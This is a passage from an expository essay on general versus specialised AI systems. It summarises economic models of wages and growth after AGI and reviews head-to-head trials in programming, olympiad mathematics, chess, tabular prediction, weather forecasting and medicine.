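The bitter lesson favours the bottom row over the top one. Breadth doesn't exempt a system from the lesson, as Cyc shows. Its team expected to encode at least a million facts, according to Wang's overview of the field, and language models have since acquired far more from text. But the lesson doesn't favour the right-hand column over the left. AlphaZero is a good example of Sutton's point because it started with little knowledge of chess beyond the rules, yet it was a specialist.

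Computing power is not enough by itself, either. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails in chess and in virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. Progress comes from searching more efficiently. For example, a learned estimate of how good a position is lets a program ignore most continuations. Such an estimate is knowledge of the domain, even if no person wrote it down.

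The lesson may still help general systems indirectly. If performance depends on computing power, developers who can pay for more of it have an advantage, and a model with customers in every industry can generate more revenue than one that only predicts protein structures. Even with the same budget, a specialised system might run out of data in its field before it runs out of computing power.

*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2023) describes such a cycle in computer chips, in which better general-purpose processors attracted more buyers, whose money paid for further improvements. It argues that as Moore's law breaks down, this cycle is giving way to specialisation, with powerful dedicated processors for some applications and slower progress for the rest. General AI models could follow the same course if their progress slowed, because a specialist would have time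 to earn back its cost before the next general model caught up with it.

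## Economic models of work after AGI

Cost decides between a general model and a specialised program, and it also decides between a machine and a person. Someone who says that AGI will do all human work may mean any of four things:

1. AI can do every task that people do for pay.
2. AI can do every task more cheaply than people.
3. Firms and governments use AI for every task.
4. No paid work is left for people.

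Each of these can be true without the next. An AI lawyer that can do the work won't get it if it costs more per hour than a human lawyer. A cheap AI doctor will see no patients where the law allows only humans to practise medicine. Firms can use AI for every kind of task and still employ people, because wages can fall until people are worth hiring again.

### A job at a falling wage

Suppose that an hour of AI time and an hour of a person's time can produce the following:

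| | Reports per hour | Consultations per hour | Reports given up for each consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or give 50 consultations in an hour, while a person can write one report or give five consultations. The AI is faster at both, but in the time it takes to give one consultation it could have written two reports, whereas the person gives up only a fifth of a report. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in consultations, an idea that goes back to David Ricardo's work on trade in the early nineteenth century. If ten people spend an hour on consultations, they give 50, which frees an hour of AI time for another 100 reports. As long as AI time is scarce, somebody gains by hiring them.

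The price of the AI limits what these people can earn. The AI needs 0.1 hours for the five consultations that a person gives in an hour, so no employer will pay the person more than the price of 0.1 AI-hours. That is $10 an hour if an AI-hour costs $100, and 10 cents if it costs $1. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, and at that rate the price would drop from $100 to $1 in about three years and four months. They also cite studies finding that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year.

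Ricardo's argument shows only that hiring a person is profitable at some wage. That wage might be too low to live on or to be legal, and at 10 cents an hour the cost of managing the worker would probably rule out the job anyway.

How much poorer the worker becomes depends on what else gets cheaper. A wage equal to the price of 0.1 AI-hours buys ten reports whether an AI-hour costs $100 or $1. If AI made everything people buy, prices would fall along with wages. But workers could buy less of anything whose price does not fall with the price of AI, such as land.

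Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, explains why firms would use AI for consultations too, rather than leave them all to people. Suppose a firm has 1,000 hours of AI time and ten hours of human labour, and each client wants one report and one consultation. If only people gave consultations, the firm could serve 50 clients. If it also put about two-thirds of the AI's time into consultations, it could serve 33,367. People would still give 50 of those consultations, but their ten hours would add only as much as one more hour of AI time.

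### Weak links

Jobs are bundles of tasks. In a task-based model, either a person or a machine does each task, and the economy combines the results into total output. If the tasks are complements, plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, so the scarcest task limits total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks "weak links". A desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because somebody must still decide which hypothesis to test.

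Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, put numbers on this. They use the same kind of formula that Whitfill and Wu applied to AI research, with σ now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, while the amount of all other work stays the same. GDP then grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

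The table shows the resulting GDP gain for software, which is about 2% of the US economy, and for cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third.

| σ | Infinitely productive software | Infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. (They give 18% for cognitive work, slightly less than the formula does.) They base the 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour in general, most of which find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ for single tasks must be lower still. They also point out that computers' share of US business income has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, although computing power has grown enormously. If computers could easily replace everything else, firms would have spent a growing share on them.

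However, the 19% is too low as a forecast because it leaves out what the displaced workers do next. If cognitive workers are half the workforce, and they move into the remaining human jobs and do them as well as the people already there, the same formula gives a gain of about 48%. This is two and a half times as much, though still modest for infinite productivity.

The paper's full model does let workers move, and it lets automation speed up research, which brings further automation. To set the pace of automation in the model, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines began to do them. By its estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti infer that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs.

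They call this measurement "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half ChatGPT's estimate, the 3.6 points fall to 0.1.

If AI continues the historical pattern, Jones and Tonetti's model puts income per person in 2060 only 13% above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In versions of the model where people keep 3% of tasks for ever, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. Under the historical pattern, though, whether machines can ever take over the last few per cent of tasks makes almost no difference for the next 75 years.

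Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that weak links are the main reason economists expect so much less growth from AI than AI researchers do. But one can accept weak links and still expect explosive growth soon. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario of the version of the model it discusses, largely because it forecasts earlier automation. In the model's two scenarios, machines start by taking over 1.7% or 4% of the remaining human tasks each year. Even at a constant 4% a year, people would still have half of those tasks after 17 years. Expecting AGI within a few years therefore means expecting automation much faster than either starting rate, and the historical data can't show whether that is realistic.

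### How wages could collapse before full automation

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) define AGI as AI that can do every task people can. They break work into very small tasks and rank them by how much computation a machine needs for each, so walking over rough ground ranks far above adding numbers. In their model, machines can do harder tasks as computing advances. Machines will eventually be able to do all human tasks if those tasks have a maximum difficulty, as the brain's finite capacity suggests. Otherwise, some work will always remain for people.

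Automation has two opposite effects on wages in this model. It makes machine output abundant, which raises the value of the human tasks that go with it. It also crowds workers into fewer tasks, which lowers their value. The crowding wins in the end, and the tipping point comes when the share of tasks that machines can do reaches

K/(K + L),

where K is the stock of machines and L the number of workers, each measured by how much work it can do. Beyond that point there is too little human-only work to go round, so some people have to do tasks that machines can do too. Since those people earn only what a machine would, competition pulls everyone else's wage down to the same level.

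If machine capacity is ten times labour, the tipping point comes when machines do 10/11, or about 91%, of tasks. In Korinek and Suh's example, where tasks are strong complements, wages climb steeply until machines do about 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85%, reaching their lowest point while 9% of tasks still need a person.

Investment can postpone the fall in wages, because a larger stock of machines raises the tipping point. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. If some work always remains that only humans can do, then with their parameter values, long-run wage growth is fastest when machines take over 9% of the remaining human tasks each year. Above 18% a year, investment can't keep up and long-run wage growth stops.

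They simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise for ever, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Complete after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

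*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) summarises these scenarios for a wider audience and attributes their differences to how complex human tasks are and how fast AI advances.

With the paper's starting values, the "collapse" in wages is a drop from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, or nearly two-thirds. In this model, people would also earn 0.5 if machines did nothing, so full automation takes away everything workers had gained from machines. Output then grows by 18% a year, and the owners of machines collect almost all of it.

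Two extensions change the outlook for wages in opposite directions. If AI also does research, better technology raises the wage floor, and wages can eventually grow without limit. Wages do worse if production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals. If 10% of income goes to that resource, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even under business as usual.

### Pay in an economy that runs on compute

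Restrepo's model has a different scarce resource, computing power. He defines AGI as knowing how to do any kind of useful work with a finite amount of compute. This makes it possible to automate everything, but doing so may waste compute.

He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without any increase in supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. As compute becomes abundant, AI takes on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because it pays too little to justify the compute.

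In both kinds of work, pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace the worker, as in the consultation example. That limit does not rise as the stock of compute grows, so labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo compares the computing power of a human brain, 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, with a speculative long-run total of 10^54 for machines. By his figures that future is far off, since he puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21, and eight billion brains have 80,000 times as much (8 × 10^25) even at the lower estimate.

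Yet he also proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it. He reasons that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so they would stay in the AGI economy only if they earned at least as much there. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If land and energy were also scarce, the zone would have to compete with AI firms for them.

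This result seems to contradict Korinek and Suh's wage collapse only because the two start from different economies. Restrepo's proof starts from an economy with no computing power. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing 61% of tasks, so workers have already gained from automation and can lose that gain, falling back to the wage they would earn without machines. Restrepo's result guarantees that people will earn at least as much as they would in a world without computers, which may be less than they earn today.

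Wages also depend on the path of the transition. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, although pay in particular trades falls at times. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better algorithms, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some wages. Workers whose skills are still irreplaceable earn a premium until AI can do the last of their tasks, and then they lose it all at once.

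### Where the models part

The table sets out the assumptions that lead these economists to different futures.

| Model | Will machines do all essential work? | Long-run growth depends on | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, business as usual | No, some always remains | The pace of automation | Declines slightly |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | Yes, within 5 or 20 years | Saving and investment | Falls towards zero |
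| Restrepo | Yes, once compute is abundant | The growth of compute | Falls towards zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, 3% never automated | No | How fast people improve | Rises towards 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | Yes | Nothing, so growth explodes | Falls to zero |

In these models, human labour can stay valuable while essential tasks still need people, and growth stops depending on people once none do. The models differ most on whether workers end up with nearly all income or nearly none, which depends on whether a small set of essential tasks is permanently beyond machines. None of the models establishes whether such tasks exist. Restrepo assumes that they don't, and Jones and Tonetti try both assumptions. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise Restrepo for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes its effects easier to analyse. His conclusions therefore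 apply only to AI that meets that definition.

The models also differ on whether AI leads to a singularity. When Korinek and Suh let AI do research, output can become infinite in finite time, because the economy reinvests what it produces in more machines, which do more research. In Restrepo's model, AI research speeds up growth but does not cause a singularity, because he fixes the growth rate of compute in advance.

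### Is AGI a milestone?

These models mostly assume that firms automate a task as soon as it is profitable. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this leaves out the slowest part of the process. In a May 2025 essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that AGI is not a milestone. When the Manhattan Project built a nuclear weapon, the explosion was unmistakable and the effect on the war was immediate. They argue that AGI would have no such clear threshold of ability, and that its effects would depend on what people do with it. In their view, if a company announced tomorrow that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans.

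A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's view with legal research. Building a better language model is an invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is an innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades, as it did for electricity and computers, because workers need training, firms have to reorganise, and legislatures have to change laws. In a later guide to AI as Normal Technology, they note that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's "thinking" models almost a year after the first was released. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. They add that an AI can't remove such obstacles by improving its own design, because they lie outside it.

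They also expect people to move to tasks that machines can't yet do. This is reasonable under the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which covers only "most" valuable work. It fails under Korinek and Suh's definition, because no such tasks would be left.

One reply is that AI may speed up its own adoption. A sufficiently capable AI could write the software that connects it to a firm's systems, draft the new procedures and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that OpenAI now sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to get its models working. This is evidence that adoption is hard today, but a future model might do those engineers' work. Staff would also not need to learn how to work with AI in roles that it replaces entirely.

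Automation can also spread without slow firms changing, if faster firms replace them. A new company built around AI has no old procedures to rewrite. If it starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share each year, it has 64% after six years. Genewein and colleagues add that any task that still needs people becomes a bottleneck, which raises the pressure to automate it.

These replies are strongest where the product is digital and anyone can enter the market, as in software or marketing. They are weak where a new firm needs a licence, a hospital or a power station, and they do not apply to air traffic control, because no start-up can take over the incumbent's airspace. The same AI could therefore transform one industry in a few years and hardly change another for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can tell from a laboratory's announcement how soon an industry will change.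 Their case that change must take decades everywhere is weaker, because their evidence comes from technologies that could not help with their own installation.

### Work that might stay human

People may keep some work because machines lack bodies, because the law requires a person, or because customers want one. Some of these reasons are likely to last much longer than others.

The need for robots is the most clearly temporary. Jones and Tonetti expect people to go on rewiring old buildings and looking after confused patients at night for at least several decades, but human bodies can do these things, so it is physically possible for a machine to do them too. Until then, the price of a robot, rather than the price of AI, limits what physical workers can earn. If a robot plumber cost $30 an hour and worked at human speed, a human plumber could charge up to $30 an hour however cheap AI became.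 Wages might fall sooner because office workers who lose their jobs could retrain as plumbers.

Legislatures can repeal legal requirements that people do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for work that society may choose to leave to people even after machines can do it as well or better, such as that of priests, judges and lawmakers. They doubt that all of these jobs would survive. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, for example, it would become hard to justify having humans judge defendants.

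They also calculate what would happen if a government held back automation across the whole economy to protect wages. In the 20-year scenario, it would step in after year 14, and wages would then keep growing instead of collapsing. The policy reduces output only a little at first, but eventually the economy forgoes almost all of the output it could have produced. A government could keep the policy indefinitely, though the temptation to drop it would grow each year. A narrower law might also save fewer jobs than it seems to, since one person can sign for a thousand machines if the law requires only a human signature.

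Of the three, only customers' preference for a human could be permanent without anyone having to enforce it. Restrepo is sceptical, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, never tired and was available at any hour. He assumes that enough compute can make up for any missing "human touch". That is plausible for therapy, where the patient mainly wants to get better, but much less so for professional sport, where spectators pay to see what people can do. Korinek and Suh raise the practical worry that robots could one day pass for people, in which case customers would need some proof that they were getting a human.

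Where customers insist on a person, compute can't replace the worker, so Restrepo's limit on wages no longer applies. Pay then depends on how much people with money want to spend on human work. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold and people spend 5% of their income on work that only humans can supply. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP today, so its total income would rise to 7.5 times its current level even though its share would be much smaller. That total depends on what people would actually pay, not just on which jobs they tell surveys they want to keep human. The calculation also leaves out how many workers would share the money. A market for human performance could make a few stars very rich while offering most people no work.

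## Trials of general models against specialised systems

The no-free-lunch theorem gives no reason to prefer either generalists or specialists, and Goldfeder and colleagues' case for specialisation depends on how a general system divides its effort. Trials on the same task can at least settle which does better in particular cases. Here, a "general" model is a language model that its maker offers for any task, such as GPT or Gemini. In some fields a general model has overtaken the specialised systems, in others a specialised system still leads, and in a third group a general model does well by calling a specialised system or building one.

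### Programming and olympiad mathematics

In 2024 OpenAI entered a specialised model, o1-ioi, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. OpenAI had given o1, its general reasoning model, extra training in programming, and staff had designed a contest strategy by hand. For each problem, the system wrote thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted the 50 most promising, the maximum allowed. It scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the human field.

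OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares this system with an early version of o3, a general model whose designers gave it no contest strategy. On the same problems and with the same limit of 50 submissions, o3 scored 396, well above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. Through reinforcement learning, o3 had developed its own strategies, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one.

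o3 was a newer model with more training than the older system, so its win doesn't show how much the hand-made strategy helped. The number of attempts also matters a great deal. According to *Towards Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the older system also passed the gold threshold when allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, 200 times the contest's limit, even without a method for choosing among its programs.

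Researchers continued to use hand-made strategies afterwards. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025), Samadi, Ficek and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download, to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. Their method resembles OpenAI's from 2024. It generates many programs, clusters them by behaviour, ranks the clusters and submits from each in turn. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes tuning the model as well as its answering procedure for the 2026 contest. The developers used the 2025 problems to choose among adaptations, so only the 2026 contest is an independent test of the result. Such specialisation helps a weaker model catch up with a stronger one.

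At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check them, and people had to translate the problems for it. It took up to three days on a single problem, while students get four and a half hours for three. A year later, two general reasoning models, a version of Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model, each scored 35, enough for gold. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in ordinary language within the students' time limit.

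Harmonic, a start-up, then reported that its specialised Lean-based system, Aristotle, had also solved five of the 2025 problems. Aristotle reasons partly in ordinary language, as general models do, so the two approaches had begun to merge. In research mathematics, the best-known results of 2026 came mostly from general models.

### Chess

Chess is the clearest case where a specialist still outperforms general models. In October 2026, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen had several models play 32 games each against eight engines of varying strength, and converted the results to ratings on the scale used by the chess website Lichess (*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*). At high reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071, compared with 2730 for the median grandmaster.

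A neural network from the engine Leela Chess Zero rates 2987 on the same scale, according to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026). An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so this network should score about 99% of the points against Gemini. It has only 240 million parameters and chooses its moves without searching through possible continuations. Engines that do search are stronger still. The report *LLMs vs Traditional Chess Engines* (2026) gives Stockfish 17.1 a rating of 3653, though on a different list, so the two figures are not comparable.

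General models lose at chess mainly because they can't keep playing well for a whole game. Bhaskar and colleagues count a move as a mistake if it lowers the player's expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's choice. In 1,000 positions from human games, Gemini's preferred move was not a mistake 89% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would play 40 moves without a mistake in about 1% of games.

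The team did not test GPT-6 Astra, released a month earlier, so the gap may be smaller now. It would have to shrink by nearly 800 points for a general model to match the network, and by more for one to compete with Stockfish.

### Tables and weather

Many of the predictions businesses pay for are made from tables of data. Each row might describe a borrower, with columns for income and debts, and the task is to predict who will default. For years the standard method was gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. LightGBM, CatBoost and XGBoost are popular versions. An engineer trains a new set of trees for every table.

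TabPFN is a single neural network that its developers train in advance on a huge variety of artificial tables. A user then shows it the rows with known answers, and it predicts the missing answers without further training. It can't hold a conversation or write a program, so it is a specialised system by any ordinary standard, but it is general in the sense that it works on many kinds of tables.

On that smaller scale, general models have outperformed specialised ones. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the November ranking of 99 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets. A pretrained network called Kumo-Tabular leads with an Elo rating of 1957, and TabPFN-3.5 is second with 1859. A tuned ensemble of LightGBM models has 1410, which implies that Kumo-Tabular would beat it in about 96% of pairings. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found the same pattern in lending.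 TabPFN-3, an earlier version of TabPFN-3.5, beat CatBoost on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting who would default and on 6 of 7 for predicting how much the lender would lose.

A system that has learned from many other tables has an advantage on small ones, and 36 of TabArena's 51 datasets have only 500 to 10,000 training rows.

Ordinary language models can read a table as text, and *TLRD* (2026) tries to teach them to reason about one by training them on written rationales. Its baselines are XGBoost, CatBoost and TabPFN, which suggests that these are still the standard. For now, a language model that has to predict defaults would do better to write a few lines of code that train LightGBM or call TabPFN than to make the predictions itself.

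The famous contests in weather forecasting have been between two kinds of specialised system. In December 2024, Google DeepMind's GenCast, a network trained on decades of weather records, beat the leading physics-based ensemble forecast on 97% of 1,320 measures. This is an example of Sutton's bitter lesson within one domain, because GenCast learned from data, while people wrote the equations in the older system. The result does not show whether a general model could forecast the weather. Similarly, AlphaFold became famous by competing against other protein-prediction programs, so its success does not show whether a general model could predict protein structure.

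### Medicine

Two 2026 trials compared general models with specialised tools for doctors and reached opposite conclusions. The main tool tested in both was OpenEvidence, a language model that draws on the medical literature. Its maker estimates that 40% of US physicians use it.

The first trial, by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that they compared two specialised tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models did better on 500 questions from two public benchmarks, MedQA and HealthBench, as judged by three AI models. Peer reviewers objected that the general models may have been trained on the benchmark answers. The general models did better again when the researchers then added 100 real questions from physicians and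 had 12 physicians rate the answers without knowing which system had produced them.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It also alleged a conflict of interest, because the team had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and the company had refused. Oermann stood by the study and said the authors had made the disclosures the journal required.

In the second trial, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of anonymous answers to questions in their own specialty. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. The same margin was −1.5 points for Claude Opus 4.8, −2.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and −21 for GPT-5.5. OpenEvidence also led on usefulness, sources, ease of checking and completeness. Many comparisons were close, however. Between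 OpenEvidence and GPT-5.5, physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy in 45% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%.

Shorter answers may explain part of GPT-5.5's poor results. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians who took part. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only about one in eighty completed the task.

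The most suspicious difference between the trials is where their questions came from. Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's own users, and they report that the NYU team took its real questions from a hospital's ChatGPT service. Each kind of system therefore won on questions that people had chosen to ask it. Doctors may well choose a system according to the question. Adam Rodman, a physician whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model.

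OpenEvidence lost on HealthBench in the first trial but led on it by 14 points on accuracy in the second, so the source of the questions can't fully explain the trials' different results. The use of AI judges doesn't easily explain the reversal either, because when Feng and colleagues gave AI models the same comparisons as the physicians, the models generally picked the same winner. The trials also used different versions of GPT and Claude and different scoring methods. Current evidence doesn't establish that either kind of system is better at answering doctors' questions.

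Tests on medical images gave a clearer result. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes MedGemma, which Google made by training its small general model Gemma 3 on medical text and images. The paper was published in October 2026, but the models it compares date from 2025. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, MedGemma scored 86.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 93.9%. MedGemma graded 75% of retinal photographs correctly, compared with 28% for Gemini. MedGemma also did much better on tissue slides, but on photographs of skin it scored 72% and Gemini scored 81%.

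Google had trained MedGemma on other images from the same retina, tissue and skin collections, which gave it an advantage. But MedGemma also scored 11 and 12.5 points higher than the best Gemini model on two collections of chest X-rays that Google had not used to train it.

### Calling a specialist or building one

Some experiments join a general model and a chess engine more closely than by letting the model call the engine. Bhaskar and colleagues built a system called Queen by connecting the Leela network to a small general language model, so that the language model could read the network's internal representation of the board while it wrote.

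They began by teaching the language model to answer simple questions about the board from the network's signals, such as which pieces could give check. GPT-5.6 Sol then supplied 15,000 sample explanations of good moves. After that, Queen improved itself in rounds:

1. It proposed three promising moves and explained the position that followed each of them.
2. Another language model merged these explanations into one account of the original position.
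3. Stockfish weeded out accounts that recommended worse moves than before.
4. Queen trained on the rest.

Seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster and about 500 points above Gemini. Queen was rated 514 without the engine, as Novaknown reported in its headline, but the team ran that test before the seven rounds, when the complete system was rated 1782. The 514 rating also means only that the model lost all 32 games. The finished Queen might lose fewer points without the engine, but nobody has tested this.

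Queen beats the general models but not the Leela network, the specialist inside it, against which it should score only about 16% of the points. Unlike Leela, Queen can explain its moves, though the explanations are uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, gave Queen 2.8 out of 5 for its use of chess ideas and gave itself 3.6. These scores may be biased, because Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own medical answers.

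Adding search also helps. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model reached grandmaster level by guiding a search program or writing out a search tree itself, while examining about as many positions as a human player would.

General models can also write a chess engine from scratch. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) reports that coding agents produced working engines in a wide range of languages. The best engines reached ratings of 1900 to 2100, and all were written in fast compiled languages such as C. Engines in unsuitable languages, such as the database language SQL, stayed below 700 or could not be rated. Most agents overestimated their engine's strength, by 200 to 1,100 points.

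A general system can build a specialist, but one it builds in a coding session is far weaker than Stockfish, which programmers have improved for years and anyone can download. Where a good specialist exists, using it works better than building a new one.

The table gives the best results of each kind from these trials.

| Field | Best general result | Best specialised result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
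| Programming (IOI 2024 problems, 50 submissions) | o3: 396 points | o1-ioi: 213 points | February 2025 |
| Olympiad mathematics (2025 problems) | Gemini and an OpenAI model: 5 of 6 solved | Aristotle: 5 of 6 solved | July 2025 |
| Chess (Lichess scale) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2201 | Leela network without search: 2987 | October 2026 |
| Tables (TabArena) | Kumo-Tabular, general only among tables: 1957 | Tuned LightGBM: 1410 | November 2026 |
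| Weather | No general model took part | GenCast: beat the physics-based ensemble on 97% of measures | December 2024 |
| Doctors' questions to OpenEvidence (accuracy, wins minus losses) | Claude Opus 4.8: −1.5 points | OpenEvidence: +25 points | June 2026 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 93.9% | MedGemma: 86.2% | 2025 models |
| Retina photographs | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 28% | MedGemma: 75% | 2025 models |

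### Unfair matches

Many published comparisons are less informative than these because one of the systems compared was weak. *GastroGPT*, from August 2025, describes a model customised for gastroenterology that expert raters scored 8.1 out of 10, against 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. Google had dropped the name Bard more than a year earlier, and OpenAI had moved on to reasoning models. The test also used only ten simulated cases.

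A trial can also be unfair because the specialised system is weak. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that LightGBM's rating on the TabArena benchmark is 1178 with default settings and 1404 when engineers tune it and combine several versions. Comparing a new model with only the default version therefore inflates its lead by 226 points. Tuning makes the comparison fairer but takes about 213 times as much training time. *TabPFN-3* (2026) includes a stronger competitor, AutoGluon, a program that spends four hours tuning and combining many models. The strongest version of TabPFN-3 beat AutoGluon by more than 100 points and was ten times as fast. However, AutoGluon's mixture included an earlier TabPFN, so the trial did not purely compare old methods with new ones.

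Chess ratings from different lists aren't comparable, even for the same model. *LLM CHESS* (2025) rated OpenAI's o3 at about 758 on its low reasoning setting, while a Kaggle tournament in August 2025, covered by Chessdom, rated o3 at 1686. Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1869 on a list that Doroshenko (2026) summarised in *AI Benchmark Digest* in April, and 2201 in Bhaskar's trial in October. The opponents, settings and scales all differed, so combining these ratings could suggest rapid progress that no single test supports.

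New questions are the best protection against models having already seen the answers. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) uses 100 positions that a program generated for the purpose, each with one best move. When the benchmark came out that December, no leading model solved as many as 40% of them. Five human players tried samples of 20, and the best two solved 75%.

The hardest confusion to remove is over the word "specialised", because it can cover general models with extra training, such as MedGemma and o1-ioi. A win for either would partly be a win for general models. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, although MedGemma often came second. It warns against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the medical models also differed in size, age and design.

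A fairer test compares a tuned model with the model it came from. The smallest MedGemma, with four billion parameters, scored 64% on MedQA, while the Gemma of the same size scored 52%. Medical training clearly helped, but less than scale did, since Gemini, which is not a medical model, scored 94%. Prompting can also substitute for medical training. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* notes that Medprompt, a set of prompting methods, let a general model match or beat medically tuned ones on standard tests.

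### What separates the fields

The popular explanation that general models win wherever people can express the task in text fits some results but not others. It fits those of MedGemma, a specialised model that loses to general models on exam questions but beats them on retinal images, tissue slides and X-rays. Chess is a counterexample, because general models still lose to specialised systems even though a single line of text describes a position completely.

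The results seem to depend on whether people have written down their reasoning. Books and websites contain many worked mathematical proofs and commented programs, but strong players can't put most of their judgement of a position into words, and eye doctors' reports rarely explain how a pattern of spots leads to a grade. The skin photographs may be an exception because they resemble the ordinary photographs in general models' training data, though nobody has tested this.

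Stockfish is strong because of its fast, exact search, but the Leela network beats every general model in the trial without any search. The design of language models also allows strong play, given the right training. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama model, from a family of general language models, that its developers trained on chess. They estimated its rating at 2630.

The supply of domain data is therefore the explanation that best fits the results, provided it also takes into account what data the general model has. Specialised systems lead where they have plenty of data that the general models lack, such as millions of chess games or labelled medical images. Where each specialised system has little data, as with most small tables, a model trained on many related problems does better. Where the general model has trained on the same kind of data, as in programming,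 the specialised system's only remaining advantage is its hand-made strategy.

Some specialised systems therefore keep their lead only because nobody has tried to train a general model to match them. An AI company could add a few billion chess positions to a general model's training data. But Epoch AI rates the broader significance of chess as low, and a company that agrees has little reason to use its computing power on the game. Hospital images are harder to add because hospitals and privacy law control access to them.

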